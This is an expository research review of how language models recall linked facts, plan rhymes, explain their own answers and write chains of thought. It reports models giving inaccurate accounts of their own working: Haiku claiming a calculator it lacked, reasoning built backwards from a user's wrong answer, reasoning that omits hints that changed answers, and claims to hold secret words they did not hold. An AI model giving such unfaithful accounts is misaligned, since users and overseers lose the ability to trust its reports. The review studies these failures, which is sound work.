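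Balesni and colleagues suspected that the failures occur because the bridge is the object of the first fact and the subject of the second. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it forms a representation that makes it output "Hay". To find Hay's birthplace, it needs the kind of representation it forms when "Hay" appears in its input, and the two representations may be quite different.

In an example from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), a model learns that a person has become a citizen of Japan and must then name the head of state of her country. Shi found that after ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B could state nearly all the new facts but correctly answered only 30 per cent of such two-hop questions. Many of their wrong answers gave the middle step, which in this example is "Japan".

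Shi compared the hidden state at the end of the bridge's description with the original model's states for the names of the old and new entities in a neutral sentence. At layer 24 of 28 in the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38 per cent of questions. In effect, the later layers usually still received a representation of the person's old country of citizenship. When Shi replaced this one hidden state with the original model's state for the new entity, Qwen2.5's accuracy on one form of the questions rose to about 55 per cent, from 21 to 28 per cent depending on the training method. Inserting the state for an unrelated entity gave at most 20 per cent. The fine-tuned model therefore still had the knowledge needed for the second step, but it represented the bridge in a form that the second step couldn't use.

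His remedy adds a term to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \left(\frac{\lVert h - e \rVert}{\lVert e \rVert}\right)^{2}$$

In this example, $h$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer after a description such as "her country of citizenship", and $e$ is the original model's state at the same layer after reading "This is about Japan". Training therefore makes the description produce nearly the same state as the name. Another term keeps the states for descriptions of other people's countries as they were. The training used no two-hop questions, but it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17 to 49 per cent on the benchmark with one invented and one real fact. Even when the question named the bridge, accuracy was only 67 per cent.

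The bridge in these tests was always something the model had already learned about, such as Japan. The method may not help with a chain like Russ, Hay and Showing, because the original model has no useful way of reading "Hay". Shi's main scores are also lenient, since they accept any short output that contains the right answer in either of two question formats. Qwen2.5's result on edited real-world facts fell from 71 to 50 per cent under a stricter score. That was still higher than the 35 per cent the unedited model scored on its own facts under the same rule, so the form of the bridge may also explain some failures on facts that models learned in ordinary training.

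### Longer chains and facts in the prompt

On natural questions, Balesni and colleagues found that frontier models of the time still did worse without written reasoning, though the gap seemed to narrow in larger models. More recently, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in open models. For *ImplicitHop*, they built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They discarded chains in which non-adjacent entities were directly linked, and tested each model only on chains whose individual facts it could recall. With written reasoning switched off, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions from memory, but none exceeded 12 per cent on questions with four or more facts.

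This decline is steeper than it would be if each link between facts succeeded independently. A four-fact chain has three links, so a model that got each link right 64 per cent of the time would get $0.64^3 \approx 26$ per cent of these chains right. The difference could come from the model running out of layers, although the longer chains may also contain harder combinations of facts.

The same models did much better when the prompt contained the facts. Even with invented names and 16 irrelevant chains mixed in, they correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94 per cent of three-hop questions. At six hops, the best model, Kimi, answered 29 per cent correctly. Accuracy at six hops was 36 to 71 per cent with real names, which let the models use their memory as well as the prompt.

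Not all facts in a prompt are so easy to combine. Detkov and colleagues also gave three models a list of connections between 50 to 60 arbitrarily named points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. The models succeeded only 9 to 40 per cent of the time, although they almost always named a direct neighbour correctly. Some of these scores are no better than random guessing, which would be right about 15 per cent of the time, since each point had about three neighbours and so roughly eight or nine points two steps away.

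Models also need a lot of training before they can do even simple versions of this task. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) asked models for a birth year that they could find only by following one link in the prompt. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent. Only 8B-parameter Transformers trained on a trillion tokens did clearly better, at about 50 per cent, and they lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of background text were added. The results in *ImplicitHop* are much better, probably because its models were larger and more thoroughly trained, though the questions differ too.

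Longer chains also cast doubt on the idea that the network works through the facts in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, decoded hidden states from GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops. On two-hop questions, they found the same order as Biran and colleagues. But on four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, they could first decode the final answer at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge at 5.6. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them.

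The network may have used a shortcut, associating words in the question with the answer, rather than solving a four-hop question in four layers. The questions that a model gets right are the ones where a shortcut is most likely to have helped. An answer that researchers can decode early may also have little influence at that stage. The step-by-step account is fairly well supported for two facts, but it may not extend to four.

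### Whether this is planning

The Dallas answer doesn't meet the first condition in Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning, which is that the goal word has to come more than one token after the input. "Austin" comes immediately after the input. "Texas" can't be the goal word either, because the model never writes it.

A model comes closer to planning when it writes more of the sentence itself. In the example "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early representation of Austin may be forward planning, but it is backward planning only if it also helps cause the word "is". Researchers could test this by suppressing the Austin features at "Texas" and measuring the probability of "is", which would probably barely change. The same applies if the sentence begins with "The capital of the state containing Dallas", because the hidden step through Texas makes the answer harder to find but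 gives it no more influence over the words before it.

A single sentence could involve both processes. Suppose a model has learned that Kevin's sister is Ana and that Ana's favourite animal is the elephant, and it has to complete "The favourite animal of Kevin's sister is". It would have to go through Ana, an unwritten intermediate step, to reach the goal word "elephant", and then use that word to choose "an". If researchers replaced Ana with another person, the animal should change. If they replaced "elephant" with "whale", the article should change to "a", but the model's representation of Ana should stay the same.

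In both two-hop recall and rhyme planning, the network represents a word that is not yet in the text, and replacing this representation changes the output to match. Replacing Texas with California leads to "Sacramento", and replacing "rabbit" with "green" at the newline leads to a line that ends in "green". A model could also leave out either representation when it explains its answer. But "rabbit" influenced the choice of a comparison earlier in the line, while Texas influenced only the answer that followed.

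The two processes also differ in how much computation they can use. The model can use a rhyme word held at the newline over several forward passes as it writes the rest of the line, but a two-hop answer has to be ready at the end of one pass. If the model writes "Texas" first, the word goes back in at the lowest layer, and the model can use all its layers to look up the capital. Back-patching imitates this without writing the word, which probably partly explains why it can correct wrong answers.

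When a model plans a rhyme, readers eventually see the word the line was leading to. But they can't tell from the answer "Austin" whether the network used Texas as a middle step or took the shortcut.

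## What models say when asked how they produced an answer

A researcher could ask Claude 3.5 Haiku whether it used Texas as an intermediate step to reach "Austin", but the reply would be useful only if it matched the process inside the network. Researchers have seldom recorded both a model's explanation and its internal process for the same answer, and the clearest case where they did is an addition problem.

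### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced its answer, 95, back through an attribution graph. They found two parallel paths. The first approximates the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The second computes only the last digit. Features for a number that ends in 9 feed a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The model then combines the two results and writes "95", the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

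The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. It is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead of 1995. This is good causal evidence for the last-digit path, because the sum of two numbers ending in 9 ends in 8.

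The team then asked Haiku for the sum in an ordinary question, requesting a one-word answer, and it replied "95". When they asked "Briefly, how did you get that?", Haiku said that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9. They also drew a graph for the worded question and found the same features, so asking in words had not made Haiku switch to the schoolbook method.

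The first step of Haiku's account is partly right, since the network does combine the 6 and the 9. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1. The rough path works with each number as a whole, so it doesn't need a separate carry.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain and learning to calculate in different ways. The model had human examples to copy only for the explanation, such as worked sums in which people carry the 1. This is plausible, but they offer it as an interpretation and did not test it separately.

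Anthropic adds that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategy. That goes slightly further than the transcript, which shows only that one explanation was wrong. "How did you get that?" can also be a request to show some working, and the schoolbook method does justify 95. Haiku presumably had to work out 6 + 9 when it wrote "15" in its reply, so the explanation may be a second, valid calculation instead of a report on the first. This is also only one reply, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, points out that a model can explain the same input differently from one run to the next.

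*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports circuits that handle each digit position separately in simple sums. Haiku's explanation would fit such a network better than it fits Haiku, although the network need not carry the 1 the way people do. Other researchers have proposed that models represent numbers as helices and add them with a "Clock" algorithm.

### Asking about rhymes and capitals

In the poem section of their paper, Lindsey and colleagues do not report asking the model about its rhyme, and in the Dallas section they do not report asking it about "Austin". They give detailed evidence that Haiku planned the rhyme in the carrot couplet, but no self-report to compare with that evidence. There is therefore no direct evidence that Haiku hides or misreports its rhyme planning.

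No one seems to have systematically asked models how they chose a rhyme, whether they planned it, or how they reached a two-hop answer, although a little-known study could exist. The closest record is an anecdote in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. They collected their examples between October and December 2024 and present this one as representative, but they did not count how often each kind of reply occurred.

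Gemini wrote three rhyming couplets and described writing them in six steps, from brainstorming to revision. It said it had jotted down words, pictured elephants on the savanna, and "read the poem aloud several times". The last claim is false because the model can't read aloud. It also wasn't a reasoning model, so it had no hidden draft to revise before it replied.

Gemini said little about rhyme. It said it had chosen a simple AABB scheme to create flow and rhythm, but it never explained a particular rhyme. It attributed the line "With trunks they trumpet, far and wide" to the sound an elephant makes and didn't mention that "wide" rhymes with "hide" in the line before. This explanation would be incomplete if the network had selected "wide" early, but nobody traced the network as it wrote, so we don't know whether it did.

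Comșa and Shanahan consider a charitable interpretation in which "thinking about" elephants stands for activity in the early layers, and choosing a rhyme scheme stands for the influence of the first couplet on later ones. They reject it because they think introspection requires more than a loose match. The self-report must be accurate, and the internal state it describes must help cause it. They think it far more likely that Gemini was imitating the way people describe writing. Its claim about reading the poem aloud is hard to explain otherwise, but that false step doesn't prove that every other step was imitation too.

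### Three likely answers

If someone asked Haiku how it produced "rabbit" and "Austin", three answers seem likely. The wordings here are invented, but each shows a different way an answer can be true without establishing how Haiku produced the word.

"I predict one token at a time" is true of a model's output but leaves open whether the network had already selected a later word. Adding "so I don't choose the rhyme until I get there" makes it a denial of planning. In Haiku's carrot couplet, that denial would contradict the evidence from the newline. It would probably be correct for the small open models that Jacopin tested, since he concludes that they choose the rhyme when they write it. Whether it would be correct for other open models depends on how one weighs the evidence from Hanna and Ameisen against that from Maar and colleagues.

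The explanation "I chose it because it rhymes" leaves out when the model chose the word. It could be true whether the model planned "rabbit" at the newline or chose it at the last moment. It would be better to ask about the timing directly, or to ask whether the model wrote "like a starving" to lead up to "rabbit". The reason could also be wrong. When researchers injected "green" into Haiku, the line no longer rhymed, so "because it rhymes" would have been a false explanation. It would have been interesting to see what Haiku said instead.

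The explanation "Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin" matches the longer route that researchers found in Haiku, but it leaves out the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which was active at the same time. The more serious problem is that a model would probably give this explanation even if it had used only the shortcut, because these facts justify "Austin". The explanation could therefore be accurate by luck. By Comșa and Shanahan's definition, it would count as introspection only if the Texas features, or some other trace of the calculation that produced the answer, had helped produce the explanation.

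### Leaving out a known cause

If researchers control what causes an answer, they can show, without tracing a circuit, that the model's explanation omits something. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was right. Three small open models chose that option about 22 per cent of the time without the sentence, and adding it raised the rate by 64 to 68 percentage points.

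The models then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because". In three of the four models, at most 1.8 per cent of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert, and in the fourth, 6.4 per cent did. This is much better evidence of omission than any single transcript. The expert's opinion clearly affected the answers, and it was in the text the model could attend to. The wording may have made omission more likely, since "because" after a multiple-choice answer invites an argument for the option, but a user who asked why the model chose that option would want to know about the expert.

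Eftekharizadeh stresses that a later explanation is a separate computation, which need not use whatever drove the answer. The explanation might use the cue without naming it, or it might build a justification from the answer alone, and the transcript would look the same either way. To tell these possibilities apart, the study pushed hidden states along a direction that identified the cue. In the most promising case, this changed the model's predictions within the explanation more than a random direction did. But a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of it had little to do with the cue's identity. Another model passed the test on one measure, but the interventions differed in size, which makes the result hard to interpret. It is well established that the explanations omit the cue, but still unclear whether they draw on it.

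*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. This is too strong as a general claim, because a model can still attend to the hidden states behind its answer while it writes the explanation.

There is also evidence that self-explanations are informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation helped another model predict what the first would do on related questions. This was true for every model in the study, and explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the predictor's mistakes. Some explanations were still badly wrong. In a dilemma about pedestrians, for example, a model's choice changed when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, contrary to its explanation.

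These results are compatible with the addition case because they measure something different. Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 predicts its behaviour quite well. Anyone who believed it would expect Haiku to get 47 + 38 right, and it probably would. An explanation can therefore predict a model's answers while describing a method the model doesn't use. Such an explanation may be enough for a reader who wants to know what the model will do next, but it doesn't help establish whether the model chose a rhyme early or late.

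### Secret words that nothing fixes

Models also make the opposite mistake of reporting a choice they haven't made. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it is thinking of an object but doesn't commit to one. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier answers, and regenerating that reply might produce a different object.

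Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a test. The model has to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and the conversation includes the reply that it has done so. In separate copies of the conversation, the researchers then ask whether the number is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. If the model holds one number and answers honestly, then

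$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"is it } i\text{?"}) = 1$$

A player who always thinks of 4 says yes only to 4, so the probabilities of a yes across all the numbers add up to 1. They also add up to 1 for a player who thinks of 3 half the time and 7 the other half, because that player says yes to each of those numbers half the time.

The team asked each question 200 times in 17 models, the newest from April 2025. For 11 of the models the sum was below 0.05, so they said no to almost every possible number. The few sums close to 1 are not good evidence of a secret number either. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, mostly because it said yes to 7 in about 60 per cent of trials and to 6 in about 20 per cent. When the range was 1 to 3, its sum rose to 2.18. It seems to have been judging which numbers sounded likely. Many of the models also favoured 7, as psychologists have found people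 do.

The same team's version of twenty questions is less convincing. GPT-4o answered up to 250 questions about the size, weight and other properties of a secret object, and contradicted itself in 86.5 per cent of games. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stable secret object. But when they told the model the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5 per cent of games. Most of these failures must have had another cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects.

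*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested four open reasoning models as hosts of the game. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether its word was a given candidate. There were five candidates, including the revealed word. To pass, the model had to say yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. The researchers deleted the models' private reasoning after every turn, as ordinary chat interfaces do.

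The models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games. A player with no word who said yes at random one time in five would pass in $0.2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 8$ per cent, so these scores are about what guessing would give. When the researchers kept the private reasoning, the pass rate rose to between 82 and 98 per cent. The models could keep a secret written in that reasoning, but they showed little sign of keeping one in hidden states alone.

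Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model can do this if it has access only to the public conversation. They argue that two games with identical transcripts could have different secrets, and the model would have to answer the next guess differently in each. The proof rules out a secret that varies while the text stays the same, but not a fixed one. A model that always played "planet" would satisfy both conditions of the theorem without any private memory. Its hidden states at the opening turn could represent "planet" every time, and later positions could attend to them, much as Haiku's later positions seem to attend to the newline.

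This may happen occasionally. In a second game, where the model plays a patient with a hidden illness, GPT-OSS 120B (an open model from OpenAI) passed 26 per cent of the time without private reasoning, and 50 per cent with a memory system that stored only the public conversation. It also tended to reveal the same illness, sarcoidosis. Defaulting to one illness would make it easier to be consistent, although nobody looked inside the model to check.

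### Three games of hangman

Baldelli and colleagues also played single games of hangman with three commercial chatbots on 25 November 2025. These games are only anecdotal evidence, but they show each chatbot's claims before and after a challenge.

GPT-5.1 said it was thinking of a secret word and that the word had no "A". Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it had thought of a word, and put an "A" in the sixth of seven places. The researchers then asked each model to be completely honest about whether the word was written anywhere in the conversation and, if it wasn't, to admit that it didn't have one. Both admitted they had no word. GPT-5.1 replied that its earlier claim "was role-play, not an actual stored state", and Sonnet 4.5 said it had responded as if it had a word.

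Gemini 3's interface also displayed a summary of its private reasoning. On the first turn, the summary listed "GALAXY" as the chosen word, and Gemini told the player it had a word in mind. On the next turn, the player asked about "A". The summary now listed "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no "A". Gemini's claim to have a word in mind was therefore probably true at the time, but the word disappeared along with the private reasoning.

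In its confession, Gemini told the player "I wasn't checking against one specific word", but according to the summary it had checked the guess against "JUNGLE". Even if the summary doesn't accurately record what the network did, Gemini's second account of the game does not fit the available evidence much better than its first.

The challenge was also leading, because it implied that a model doesn't have a word unless the word is in the text. That is wrong in general, since Haiku already had "rabbit" when it began its second line, before the word was in the text. GPT-5.1 accepted the premise and said it had no hidden place to store a word. A model that was holding a word in its hidden states might have said the same.

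The table compares these cases with the rhymes and the two-hop answer.

| Case | Evidence about the process | What the model said | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 36 + 59 | Lindsey and colleagues traced a rough path and a last-digit path | It added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens | Mostly contradicted |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, "rabbit" | Interventions at the newline changed the rhyme and the line | No question on record | Untested |
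| Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Austin" | Swapping Texas for California changed the answer; a shortcut was also active | No question on record | Untested |
| Small open models, couplets | Jacopin found no plan at the newline | No question on record | Untested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, elephant poem | None from inside the network | It brainstormed, chose a rhyme scheme and read the poem aloud | Reading aloud is false; the rhyme is untested |
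| Open models, expert's opinion in the prompt | Eftekharizadeh showed that the opinion changed many answers | Other reasons, almost always | Omits a cause |
| 17 models, secret number | Huang and colleagues found that most denied nearly every number | It had thought of a number | Unsupported in most models |
| Gemini 3, hangman | A reasoning summary named "GALAXY", then "JUNGLE" | It had a word; later, it had been checking no specific word | First claim true for one turn at most; second doubtful |

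### Where the word-by-word story comes from

A model that says it simply predicts the next word could have learned to say so from what people write about language models. Even Anthropic's researchers had expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to write couplets without planning ahead, but they found that it plans its rhymes. They published this finding in March 2025, five months after Haiku's release, so Haiku can't have learned about its rhyme planning from their paper.

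Imitation explains the other self-reports at least as well. Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud and Haiku's claim to have carried a 1 could both be copied from what people say when they describe their own work. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports some limited success in testing for real introspection, but acknowledges that models may also make up claims about their states because their training data include many examples of people introspecting.

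Companies also train their models to describe themselves, which may teach them another standard explanation. Comșa and Shanahan asked another Gemini model, Pro 1.0, to estimate its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. It usually replied that it had no such setting, and in the printed example it added that "traditional language models" do. The reply was false and sounds like a trained self-description, but the sources don't show which stage of training produced it. Researchers could ask a model the same question before and after it is trained to describe itself, though a base model may not give useful answers about itself.

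The effect of the question's wording is easier to see. When Comșa and Shanahan told Gemini Pro 1.0 that it was a language model with a sampling temperature, it sometimes tried to estimate the temperature, and it got this right when the temperature was low. In the hangman games, all three chatbots gave one account while playing and the opposite account when the researchers asked them to admit it. The same model might well give incompatible accounts of how it wrote the same line if one person asks "Do you just predict the next word?" and another asks "How did you plan that rhyme?"

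People do something similar. Comșa and Shanahan cite Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper on verbal reports among the work that casts doubt on whether people have privileged access to their own minds. On this view, people explain their own behaviour much as they would explain someone else's, sometimes by rationalising it afterwards. The comparison makes Haiku's mistake less strange, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is the same.

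Newer models' answers about rhyming are also hard to interpret, because their training data may include Anthropic's finding that Haiku picks a rhyme, such as "rabbit", before starting the line. A newer model that says it does the same could be repeating that finding. Its answer might still be true, but confirming it would take evidence from that model's own hidden states.

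## Written reasoning that starts from an answer already chosen

A model sometimes favours an answer before it starts reasoning, and it can then write steps that end there, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". This is backward planning, with the answer as the goal. A reader will naturally assume that the reasoning led to the answer, because a chain of thought, unlike a self-report, comes before the answer.

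Maar and colleagues, who count such reasoning as planning, argue that a model must already be considering a suggested wrong answer before it begins to justify it. That is likely, but the behaviour alone doesn't prove it. The suggestion stays in the prompt, so it could influence each step a little even if the model hadn't settled on an answer at the start. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell which of these happened.

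### Working back from the user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku's written reasoning on three maths problems. One required the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph shows that Haiku found it by computing the square root of 64, so the written step matches the actual computation.

Another problem required cos(23423), which Haiku can't compute directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. They acknowledge that their method could have missed something, and that Haiku's guess might reflect which values are likely. The cosine of a random angle, for example, is above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29 per cent of the time, although those values make up only a tenth of the range. A guess based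 on such likelihoods would still differ from the calculation that Haiku described.

The remaining problem used the same cosine, which Haiku again had to multiply by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. This time the graph does contain a calculation, which works backwards from the user's answer. Features for the user's 4 combine with features for dividing by 5 to activate features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which promote an "8" as the next digit. The written reasoning multiplies 0.8 by 5 to get 4, although the network had got the 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5. The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way.

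Interventions support this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the number the user suggested, Haiku's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at the new number. Its reasoning on the square-root problem included second-guessing but always reached the correct answer.

This is good evidence of backward planning, because the suggested answer determined an earlier step, which then led to that answer. It is weaker evidence that Haiku formed a plan of its own. Haiku came up with "rabbit" itself, whereas the 4 was already in the prompt, where later positions could attend to it at any time. The graph also can't show why Haiku relied on the user's number at all, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial, and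 they had a clear guess about what they would find. The example shows that a model can reason backwards from a hint, but not how often models do.

### How often models mention a hint

Other researchers have tested this on a larger scale without looking inside the model. They add a hint to a question, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The best-known early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), it used tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In some prompts, the positions of the correct answers in the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others an authority figure had suggested an answer. These cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

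Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of their six hints appealed to the model's tendency to agree with users or to stay consistent. Others marked an answer with a visual pattern or put it in metadata, and the last two involved exploiting a grader and using unethical information. They measured

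$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{answers that switched to the hinted option and whose reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{answers that switched to the hinted option}}$$

The disclosure rate is the share of answers changed by a hint for which the reasoning mentions that hint. If a hint changes 20 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in five of those 20, the rate is 25 per cent. According to Young, the rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete.

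Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. The rates at which models mentioned the hint varied much more, from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low scores of 2025 are not typical of all reasoning models. But the exact rates are uncertain because they depend on how mentions of a hint are identified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three different methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

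Keyword searches found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' private reasoning but in 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not it concerns a hint. A keyword search can also count reasoning as an acknowledgement when it mentions a hint only to dismiss it.

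Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test itself. They argue that reasoning which doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. If so, a model that writes several explanations should sometimes include the hint. They sampled 128 responses per question from three small models and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ explanations mentions it:

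$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, and $c$ is the number of those that mention the hint. When the hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, Gemma 3 4B's score rose to nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$. The other two models stayed below 0.5.

A model can get a high score even if it rarely mentions the hint in any one response. If it mentioned the professor in only 13 per cent of its responses to every question, it would still score $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. A user normally sees one response, so the rate of mentions per response matters more than this score. Taking more samples also made little difference when the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares beside an answer. By the researchers' own reasoning, incompleteness doesn't explain those omissions well.

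Their other argument is stronger, because they found that reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without ever mentioning the hint. In the hinted cosine example, the user's suggested answer of 4 determined the value 0.8, and the written steps lead from 0.8 back to 4. But besides omitting the hint, that reasoning gives a false value for the cosine, chosen to fit the answer, and mentioning the hint would not correct it.

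### Reading the answer before the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning that a model generates after the conclusion has been established. To detect it, the researchers cut a chain of thought short and made the model answer from what was left. If the answer stays the same, the missing steps probably weren't needed. They note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, because a model could settle on an answer and then accurately write out its reasons.

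Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a linear probe on hidden states to predict a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning. They applied the probe at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5B to 9B parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. One kind asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone. The others concerned the order of objects, the acceptability of an action and the plausibility of a claim about sport.

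They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the AUC with the five models' average accuracy when they answered directly and when they reasoned first.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning, lowest to highest model |
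|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Acceptable actions | 86% | 86% | 0.99–1.00 |
| Claims about sport | 72% | 82% | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.69–0.88 |

On the first two tasks, written reasoning barely helped, and the probe could predict nearly every answer in advance. On logical deduction, reasoning helped and the probe did much worse. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out those answers while they write, and in general this seems right. But the benefit of reasoning did not closely track how hard the answers were to predict. Reasoning helped with sport about as much as with logic, yet answers about sport were easier to predict. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on the logic problems, 24 percentage points, but it also had the highest probe AUC on them. A probe may therefore detect a tentative early answer that usually turns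 out to be right, even when the reasoning that follows is useful.

The researchers also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed at most 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The early answer is therefore more like a default than a final decision, because the models can reach it without the reasoning but often change it when the reasoning supports a different answer.

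*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for reasoning models deciding whether to call an external tool. The researchers trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B with two collections of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Before the first token of reasoning, the probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models and both collections. These early predictions agreed with predictions from the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time.

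This doesn't necessarily mean the model had made a decision. Whether a tool is useful depends mostly on the request and the available tools, both of which are in the prompt. If the model had only detected a mismatch between them, the probe would still have enough information to predict the outcome. As with the probes for answer length, only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information.

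### Steering the answer and reading what follows

Esakkiraja and colleagues made a steering vector for tool calls the way Maar and colleagues made one for rhymes, and added it while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. In one test, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model reasons that it can't play music and tells the user so. With steering, it again notes that the tool only adjusts the volume, then concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100.

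At the strongest setting, steering towards a tool call changed Qwen3's decision in 62 of 100 When2Call cases and GLM's in 21. On BFCL, it changed 53 of Qwen3's decisions and 79 of GLM's. Steering with vectors from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. Two other language models then classified the new reasoning. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering had made Qwen3 call a tool. In 53 of these, they judged that the reasoning invented facts or intentions to justify the call, and in the other five that it dismissed an obstacle it had acknowledged.

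Steering is also weaker evidence here than it is for rhymes. Maar and colleagues multiplied their difference vector by 1.5 and added it at one token. Esakkiraja and colleagues multiplied theirs by up to 12, or 30 for GLM on BFCL, and kept adding it as the model wrote. At a multiplier of 4, it changed only 6 to 16 per cent of Qwen3's decisions. Adding the vector throughout could have distorted each step of the reasoning, or the final decision, without altering any choice the model had made beforehand. Steering towards a tool call was also about twice as effective when Qwen3 reasoned first as when it answered directly. That would be surprising if the reasoning only justified a fixed decision, and it suggests that some of the influence passed through the text.

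Cox and colleagues also steered at every token after the prompt, and they acknowledge that the vector may have acted directly on the final answer. The vector generally changed far more answers than random vectors of the same size did. In one case, a model that had correctly judged a claim about Lionel Messi implausible changed its answer after writing the false premise that he is a basketball player, which fits the idea of backward planning well. In another case, a model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest". Because the model changed its conclusion without writing steps that lead to it, this case doesn't fit the idea well.

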